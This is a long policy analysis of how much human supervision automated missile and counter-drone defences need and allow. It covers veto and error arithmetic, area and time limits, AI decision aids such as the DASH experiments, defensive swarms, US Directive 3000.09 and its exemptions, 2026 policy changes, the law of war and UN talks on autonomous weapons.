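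This result depends heavily on the assumption that the operator catches half of the mistakes. With fifteen tracks on the screen and 3 seconds to look, an operator has a fifth of a second for each, and automation bias makes objections even less likely. The operator would need software to flag doubtful tracks, but software can misidentify a track without flagging it. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet that matched the computer's description of a missile.

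Operators can also veto shots at real missiles by mistake. If they do this for one real missile in a hundred, the ship does not fire at 12 of the 1,200 missiles in the example, and about 11 more get through. That harm has to be weighed against the 1.5 wrong engagements that vetoes prevent.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who is in the air. A missile that gets through may kill dozens of sailors, while a wrong engagement may kill two aircrew or everyone on an airliner. Near a busy airport, there might be 30 friendly tracks in each attack instead of three. The software would then make 30 wrong engagements, of which the same veto would prevent 15.

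### Limiting automatic fire by area, time and type of target

Crews can also make most of these decisions in advance, by restricting where, when and at what the system may fire automatically. Time limits are the easiest to evaluate. If three friendly aircraft come within range during a ten-minute attack, about 432 would do so in a day at the same rate. With the same 1% error rate, a system left in automatic mode all day would wrongly engage about four of them. A system switched on only for the ten-minute attack would make one such mistake in about 33 attacks. Keeping the system off until it is needed therefore cuts mistakes by a factor of 144, compared with a factor of two for a veto that catches half of them.

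A time limit on automatic mode works only if someone knows the attack is coming. Cooperative missiles that approach with their radars off would give crews less warning. Crews can partly compensate by switching to automatic mode on weaker signs of danger, but they would then spend more hours in that mode.

Area limits keep automatic fire away from air corridors and friendly bases. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish strike drone, tested with NATO backing, that chose what to hit but relied on a map a person had drawn. The drone attacks rather than defends, but human judgement is applied through the map, much as it is through area limits.

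Missiles that approach from several sides make area limits harder to use. The crew of a ship near a coast might allow automatic fire only toward the open sea, where airliners are rare. If some of the missiles come over the land, the operator has to approve each shot at them while the system deals with the rest. The crew could widen the area, but then the airliners would be inside it. Limits on the type of target, such as a minimum speed or a maximum height, have a similar weakness, because they depend on missiles behaving as the crew expected.

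### Decoys and changing formations

Pre-set rules are based on the attacks their writers had in mind. A decoy that flies like a missile meets a rule's conditions, so the system fires interceptors at it and will do the same next time unless someone changes the rule. A real missile that changes its speed, height or course in flight may fall outside those conditions for part of its approach. Loosening the rule to cover such missiles would put more friendly aircraft at risk, as in the Aegis example.

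A classifier trained on examples can handle more variety, but only of the kinds in its training data. A model might learn that tracks arriving together are missiles. It could then overlook missiles that stay apart until the last moment, or report four friendly jets flying home in formation as a salvo.

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a CNAS study of drone defence, describes related weaknesses in the sensors that feed such software. Microphones and radio detectors identify a drone by comparing it with a library of known signatures, so a new model may not match anything. Optical cameras are of little use in fog, and camouflage may confuse software that recognises objects in images. The study also warns that the Pentagon often tests counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones, which creates false confidence. A classifier that does well in such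 tests might do much worse against a mixture of real weapons and decoys.

Suppose twelve missiles arrive with twelve decoys. If a ship fires at all 24 objects, and fires again at any the first shot misses, it uses 31.2 interceptors on average, and an average of 1.08 missiles get through. With software that tells missiles from decoys correctly nine times out of ten, the ship fires at only twelve objects on average and uses half as many interceptors, 15.6. But the software mistakes an average of 1.2 real missiles for decoys, and because the ship doesn't fire at those, the average number that get through doubles to about 2.2. A ship with plenty of interceptors should probably ignore the sorting, while one that is running out may have to accept it.

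No operator can sort 24 objects in a few seconds, but between attacks people can study recordings, find out which objects were decoys and change the rules. Iranian commanders adapted between waves in June 2025, and a defender can do the same. People can keep up with this kind of supervision, but it cannot help against a formation that the missiles use for the first time. A hurried change can also introduce a mistake, and the crew may not have time to test the change before the next wave.

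### AI that sorts threats and assigns interceptors

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect that as the volume of attacks rises, American operators will be unable to work through every step by hand for many drones at once. They recommend AI that speeds up identification and the choice of weapon. With such an aid, a person judges a finished proposal and still decides whether to fire.

The best-documented tests are the US Air Force's DASH experiments, held in Las Vegas in 2025. They tested battle management, such as choosing aircraft and weapons for a target, not missile defence. In the second experiment, that summer, software proposed ten options in about 8 seconds, while human teams took about 16 minutes to propose three, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Some of the software's options would not have worked, such as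 those that matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Claude concluded that a person would still have to check the options "for the foreseeable future".

The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable. It reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Each company averaged about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a person could check. The operator can look at the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking matters as much as the solutions.

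In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams supplied tools to American, British and Canadian operators. Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the options from the best tools were viable, compared with 48% of those that people produced. The software took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may explain why the people did so badly. The 97% figure also covers only the best tools. The simulation could not fully model the weather, which had caused trouble in the second experiment, so staff introduced its effects by hand.

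Even 97% accuracy would leave errors in some plans for a large attack. If an aid assigns interceptors to twelve missiles and each assignment has a 97% chance of being sound, the whole plan is sound only 69% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. In the other 31%, an operator who approves the plan with one decision would approve at least one bad assignment. In many cases that would waste an interceptor or assign too few to a missile, which is less serious than shooting down a friendly aircraft. The aid would also produce the plan far faster than a crew could.

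Operators' trust in the tools rose during the DASH experiments. An Air Force lieutenant told Henley that she had been sceptical, but found that the tools gave "about 80% solutions", which were a good starting point. That is encouraging for planners who have several minutes to improve a draft, but a missile defence crew has no time to do so. Hawley's experience with Patriot also suggests that growing trust may lead operators to check less.

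Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that decision aids deserve as much legal and ethical attention as autonomous weapons. When time is short, the system is opaque and people can take in only so much, a person can keep the formal authority to decide but have little real part in the decision. One of their examples is nuclear early warning, where time is inherently short. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics similarly warned that AI may find targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned with choosing targets to attack, where a commander can usually wait. Missile defenders often cannot, which strengthens both the worry that human approval will be nominal and the case for using decision aids.

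The number of approvals alone does not show whether people checked each target properly. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine says that a Ukrainian targeting platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. That is about one every 50 seconds around the clock, a rate that fifty analysts could check carefully but two exhausted ones could not. Armed forces that use such aids could publish how often operators reject a proposal and how long they spend reviewing it, but few do.

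### Defensive swarms

Another option is to defend against a group of drones with another group of drones. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it demonstrated this at a US Army event called T-REX, with one operator managing all the defensive drones. A radar detected a hostile swarm, and software released the defensive drones from a truck-mounted launcher. They formed a three-dimensional wall in the attackers' path. According to the company, the wall changed shape when the attackers split up or accelerated, and it still worked after two of the defensive drones briefly lost contact.

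All of this comes from the maker, which lists a lock on a target among the results but does not claim that its drones destroyed one. The operator's main decision is to switch the group into a mode that lets the drones lock on to individual attackers and hit them. The second Patriot accident of 2003 showed that changing a mode can amount to an order to fire, so the operator has to understand this before making the switch.

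Yoge Patel, then head of the British company BlueBear, told European Security & Defence that the answer to a swarm was to "send out swarms". The magazine reports a live trial with Britain's defence laboratory in which one operator coordinated more than 20 drones. Patel said the operator is always on the loop. With 20 drones in the air, however, the operator supervises their shared task, such as guarding an area, rather than each drone's choice of target.

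Defensive drones could give a human operator more time to decide. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, crews can launch them before a threat arrives and keep them waiting overhead. The system could therefore launch them automatically at the first sign of an attack, and the operator could decide during the flight whether they should strike. If the alarm was false, the drones can return. An interceptor missile cannot wait overhead or return, so the decision to launch one carries most of the risk.

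Such drones suit slow targets best. An interceptor drone has to be faster than an attacker to chase it, and most are much slower than a missile. A wall of drones only has to be in the missile's path, but it needs time to get there. At 30 metres per second, a drone could move about 2.8 kilometres in the 92 seconds between an ordinary cruise missile's appearance on the horizon and its arrival, and less than a kilometre in the 31 seconds that the faster missile takes. Cooperative missiles attacking from several sides could avoid a wall on one side, so the defender would need drones waiting all around the ship. Like the attackers, the drones depend on radio links and shared software.

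### Gaining time, or needing less of it

The options so far require the operator or the software to do more in the time available. Other measures lengthen that time or reduce the harm from a slow decision. In the worked example, each extra second of delay before both shots requires another 2.7 kilometres of warning distance. The 5-second veto left no time for a second round, but the ship would have had time if its radar had first detected the missiles at 29.6 kilometres instead of 27.6. By the earlier formula, that would require mounting the radar about 4.5 metres higher. A 20-second decision would need about 62 kilometres of warning, which generally means a radar on an aircraft or on another ship closer to the attack.

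The US Air Force's new modernisation plan, Force Design 2026, puts early detection and coordination ahead of reliance on interceptors, according to TechRadar's *US Air Force announces new focus on sensors and autonomous warfare*. Much of the plan is classified. Pettyjohn and Campbell favour long-range passive sensors, which listen or watch without transmitting and so do not reveal their position. Ukraine already tracks Shahed drones with microphones on mobile phone masts. Passive sensors tend to locate targets less accurately than radar, so defenders often use them to raise the alarm, then switch on a radar to aim.

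Cheaper weapons make delay less harmful, mainly against drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the cost of a guided rocket at under $20,000 and that of short-range missiles at $450,000 to $1 million. A crew with plenty of rockets can fire two at each drone without first checking whether one was enough. These rockets are not an effective defence against a fast sea-skimming missile. A laser costs little per shot but must stay on one target at a time. Air-burst shells can bring down three or four drones that fly close together, but a group that can change its formation can avoid this by spreading out.

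High-power microwaves can disable many small drones at once, and Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the most promising weapon against swarms. However, microwaves have a range of only a few kilometres. A missile flying at 900 metres per second crosses 3 kilometres in just over 3 seconds, so a crew using microwaves against it would have to let the system fire automatically. The pulses can also damage friendly electronics, which makes a mistake serious.

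Jamming needs less supervision than firing, because a friendly aircraft that loses its navigation signal for half a minute will usually recover. A defence could jam automatically while an operator decides about interceptors, and the jamming might also break the links between cooperative missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that frequency-hopping radios can overcome jamming, as can drones that guide themselves in the final approach.

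Dispersal, shelters and decoys on the ground reduce the harm done by a weapon that gets through, which gives the crew more freedom to hold fire. An air base that has spread its aircraft among many shelters may be able to withstand three or four hits, so its operators can wait when a track might be a returning pilot. A destroyer that two hits would disable has no such margin. These measures also have drawbacks. Moving units slows their operations and complicates supply, and hangars may fail against a swarm. People need warning to reach a bunker, which the soldiers at Port Shuaiba did not get. Walls, overhead nets and dispersal work without warning, even against a weapon that no sensor has detected.

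## What do military and international rules allow?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and US policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The US Navy can field a gun that fires at missiles on its own while a crew watches, and this gun does not need the review by senior officials that most other autonomous weapons do. The rules are less clear for a defence that covers a whole region, and stricter for a weapon that seeks out the enemy's launchers.

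### What US policy requires of every weapon

The US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It binds only US forces, so it did not apply to the Kuwaiti crews who shot down three American F-15Es in 2026. The Pentagon can also change it without Congress's approval.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level and doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. The appropriate level might be a person approving each target in an air strike, or a person deciding beforehand when to switch on a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile.

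The policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, which no operator can stop. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide at both stages, joined by the official in charge of research at the first and the official in charge of buying weapons at the second.

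Pentagon statements have added to the confusion. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. Phalanx and Patriot select and strike targets autonomously in automatic mode, so the statement is true only if their software does not count as AI. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 survey with Scharre, directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the revised directive came out. He said the original directive had left some things unstated, which may have contributed to "perceptions of confusion", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

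Some requirements in the 2023 text address failures that Patriot crews experienced in 2003. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time. An area limit should prevent cases like the one in which an interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18. The operator's display must also show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. On the night of the F-18 incident, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not realise that the batteries would then fire by themselves.

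The directive also requires the Pentagon to test weapons against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. For a defence against cooperative missiles, that should mean tests with decoys and changing formations. The directive does not specify how many tests are needed or what error rate would be acceptable.

### The exemption for missile defence

Most missile defences do not need the senior review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) allowed the armed forces to field a human-supervised weapon through the ordinary approval process if it was meant for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon had to defend a fixed site with people in it, or be on board the crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft it defended, and it could not select people as targets.

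This wording closely resembles the argument for supervised weapons, as might be expected, since Scharre led the team that wrote the policy. A cooperative missile attack would usually be both time-critical and a saturation attack, so existing policy already allows American crews to respond with automatic fire. The directive does not require the break in Aegis's firing sequence or the limits on Patriot crews, which come from custom and commanders' orders.

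The 2023 revision widened the exemption to "networked" defence. It now covers a weapon that defends a base from somewhere else, or a crewed platform other than the one carrying it. The 2012 exemption for ships covered only "onboard defense", so it was doubtful whether it applied to a destroyer that automatically shot down a missile heading for a nearby ship. The old wording fitted badly with Hughes's model, in which ships that can protect one another do much better when an attacker concentrates on one of them.

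The revision also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it does not contain the words "local" or "intercept" or mention time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it lets a supervised gun automatically protect a drone boat from a single slow attacker, even if an operator would have ten minutes to study it. This is odd because losing a drone boat kills nobody, so there is less reason to risk a mistaken shot. The drafters may have been thinking of vessels with poor radio links, whose operators would see an attack late.

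Both defensive exemptions now cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. On an ordinary reading, an aircraft is materiel even with a pilot inside, so Iran Air 655 and the Tornado would both have been permitted types of target. This limit does little to protect aircrews and passengers, who still depend on the defending crew and its software to identify their aircraft correctly.

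An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. The armed forces still have to test it, train its operators and check that it complies with the law of war. Under the 2023 text, the Pentagon's buyers also have to record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need senior officials' approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

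Outsiders cannot check how officials apply these rules. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). If the department interpreted "local defense" very broadly for some system, the public would probably not know.

### Where the exemption ends

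The exemption is easy to apply to a gun on a ship but hard to apply to a network. The table gives one reading of how both texts apply to some hypothetical uses of supervised weapons, though the Pentagon's lawyers might read them differently.

| Use of a supervised weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A destroyer's gun fires at a missile about to hit the destroyer | Exempt | Exempt |
| The destroyer fires at a missile heading for a crewed ship nearby | Doubtful | Exempt |
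| A battery 20 km from an air base defends the base | Doubtful | Exempt |
| A gun protects a deployed drone boat | Review needed | Exempt |
| Launchers in several countries defend a whole region | Doubtful | Depends on the meaning of "local" |
| A missile searches for enemy launchers and strikes them | Review needed | Review needed |

A ship defending itself meets every condition as long as the attack is fast or large. A lone slow drone gives the crew minutes to decide, so it is hard to call its attack time-critical. The exemption covers the use the armed forces intend for a weapon, which for Phalanx is clearly defending the ship against missiles. But commanders also have to keep their use within the exemption, so a captain who left the gun in automatic mode all day against occasional slow drones would have a weaker claim to it. The text does not specify how little warning or how many targets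 an attack must involve to qualify.

The exemption gives no distance for "local", so it is unclear whether a network covering a region would qualify. A Patriot battery protecting a nearby air base should qualify. A regional network might connect radars and launchers in five Gulf states and fire at any missile heading for any of them. Every shot would defend some particular place, so officials could describe the network as many overlapping local defences. On that reading, "local" would exclude almost nothing. A stricter official might ask whether the launcher and the defended site belong to one command, or how far apart they are.

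The wording of the exemptions raises other problems for the network. One covers "installations with personnel", which in military usage usually means bases, so it fits a city or a desalination plant poorly. An unattended radar is not an installation with personnel, a vehicle or a vessel, so neither exemption obviously covers its defence. Iranian strikes in 2026 showed that radars can be among the first things worth defending.

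A crew defending a region against ballistic missiles also has more time, usually minutes to decide on the first shot, though only seconds to decide on a second. A careful rule could let the system fire the second shot by itself but require a person to approve the first. The directive leaves that choice to commanders.

Connecting an existing battery to such a network might trigger a review. Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon that officials have already approved needs a new review if changes to its software, missions, operating environment or targets take it outside that approval. A system that has always relied on the exemption has no earlier senior approval, so whether it needs review depends on whether the new use is still local defence. A working group of Pentagon officials advises on whether a weapon needs the senior review.

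Automatic strikes on launchers are the clearest case. A launcher is materiel, and destroying one may save more lives than any interceptor. Cicurel credited such strikes with the steep drop in Iran's missile fire early in the 2026 war. But a missile that hits a launcher hundreds of kilometres away is not defending locally or intercepting an attack, so a weapon that finds and strikes launchers on its own needs the senior review even with an operator watching, though it could still pass.

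The looser exemption for drones could be read to cover strikes on launchers. If a shore launcher threatens a drone boat, striking the launcher arguably "defends" the boat, and the exemption does not limit defence to interception. The Pentagon probably did not intend this, and adding a few words would settle the question.

A weapon can also avoid the senior review if a person selects its targets and it has no autonomous mode. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. For example, an operator who picks out four launchers on a satellite image and sends four missiles at them has selected a specific group.

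The same definition applies to the group approvals in the previous section. If a crew approves the twelve tracks on its screen, the engagement is semi-autonomous. If the software can then add a thirteenth track without the crew's approval, the weapon is autonomous and needs the defensive exemption. A small software change can therefore move a system from one category to the other, even though the operator does exactly the same thing.

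### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). On 16 September Oliverio still described the 2023 text as the rule in force, and the Pentagon had published no replacement by late September. It is unclear whether it has issued one since, and a new version could stay out of public view for some time, as the April targeting doctrine did.

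Trump's memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. In it, he seeks faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them as needed. A supervised missile defence meets that definition, and the memorandum doesn't require people to approve each shot. An update could therefore widen the defensive exemption without contradicting the memorandum.

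The memorandum appeared during a dispute over fully autonomous weapons. The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its technology in such weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it in any way it deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Anthropic sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its products. Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. Limits on how American weapons use AI would then have to come from the government's own rules.

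Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would offset the risk if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. According to a summary from Senator Gallego's office (2026), he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the department had studied enemies who might deliberately cause an accident to turn a host country against American bases. Missile defence faces this danger because an enemy who understood a battery's rules might try to get it to fire at an airliner.

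The targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers attack rather than defence. According to NDTV, it describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Offensive targeting would then divide work between human and machine as missile defences have since the 1980s. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. It does not override Directive 3000.09, so a weapon that found and struck launchers under human monitoring would still need the senior review.

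In November, Hegseth issued new guidance telling officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the Pentagon's release on the original memo, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requesters tell the defence secretary's office if an official has not acted within 30 days. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

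According to the release, the memo does not change the rules on when forces may fire at drones, so it does not give any system permission to fire automatically. However, officials who refuse to approve a weapon must now send the task force a written reason, which makes approval the easier choice. This may be sensible for a jammer that has already passed its tests. It is riskier for software that changes often, because the safety review is repeated only if someone recognises that an update has created a new risk.

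Weapons programmes may also not be following the existing guidance closely. Under the directive, any AI in a weapon must meet the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of them said their project's requirements were not "aligned" with the department's responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The survey sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a memo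 that is not a formal order. Still, a supervised defence that skips the senior review depends more on these checks than other autonomous weapons do.

Congress has also been working on rules. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, added a provision to the annual defence bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Both houses must pass such a provision in the same bill for it to become law.

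The effect on missile defence would depend on the final wording. "Authority" over lethal force could mean that a person sets the rules and can stop the weapon, which Aegis and Patriot crews already do. If it meant that a person must approve each lethal shot, the law would have to define "lethal". An interceptor fired at a missile kills nobody, but one fired at an aircraft usually kills someone, and the system may mistake one target for the other.

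The Pentagon is also creating a command for drones and other uncrewed weapons. Its planners were to consult Congress by the end of December about the powers the command needs, and they want it to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the planners as writing that, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That suggests Congress may have less influence over autonomous weapons than its committees would like.

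### The law of war has no defensive exemption

The law of war applies to missile defence even where the Pentagon's directive grants an exemption. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Anyone who fires an interceptor must therefore distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions, just as anyone who launches an air strike must. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duty to distinguish.

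This does not make an automatic defence illegal. A crew that sets a height limit to exclude airliners, keeps its map of air corridors current and switches off automatic mode after an attack is taking precautions. A crew that left the system in automatic mode beside a busy airport, with no sign of a threat, would have trouble defending that choice after an accident. The legal test is whether people acted reasonably on the information they had, so both the time available and the decisions they made long before the attack matter.

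### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. About 100 states supported binding rules, and before the November conference seven of them, including Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, proposed formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

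The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a major achievement. In InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), an unnamed diplomat from a country that favours new law found the deal disappointing but thought it could have been much worse. Human Rights Watch described it as "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

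Russia did the most to slow the meeting down. Diplomats said its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal sessions. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol. Its inclusion is notable because Ukraine's Octopus drones can shoot down Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Ukraine apparently either expects a protocol to allow such weapons or thinks limits on Russia would be worth accepting limits on its own weapons.

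The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. A supervised defence that fires at missiles does not target people, so it would normally fall under the restrictions. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed limits on the type of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces use such weapons. It has also proposed human supervision and the ability to switch the weapons off. Crews of automatic defences already work with many of these limits.

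The ban on unpredictable weapons could affect some future defences. The fixed rules of Phalanx or Aegis are fairly predictable, although Montgomery's operators found it hard to foresee how Aegis's rules would interact. A classifier trained on examples might behave unexpectedly when missiles used a new formation. Whether that made it legally unpredictable would depend on the definition, and on how much testing a state could show to others without revealing military secrets.

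Human Rights Watch has been more suspicious of automatic defences. In 2012 it described them as a step toward fully autonomous weapons and said their operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. But the ban it proposed was aimed at weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. For a missile defence, the disagreement would then be about whether the operator's supervision is real, which Bode and Watts doubt most.

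In 2022 a group of governments that included France, Germany and the Netherlands took a middle position, proposing to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate the others. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun would be regulated rather than banned. China has also said that it favours a ban, but its 2022 description of an unacceptable weapon was very narrow. The weapon would have to be lethal, free of human control throughout its operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning on its own. A missile defence with an off switch would not meet this description, and neither would a cooperative missile that its operators could recall.

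In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations, according to the Red Cross. Such resolutions are not binding. Some observers and former military officials have said that states should prepare to negotiate outside the UN, according to InfoCom. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

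A treaty of that kind would bind only the states that joined it, and the largest makers of automatic defences might not join. An American ally that had joined would then need to know whether its radars could feed a shared network in which American launchers fired automatically. Rules like those the Red Cross proposes would probably allow this if the network fired only at missiles and within a set area. The ally would find it much harder to accept a network that also attacked enemy launchers automatically.
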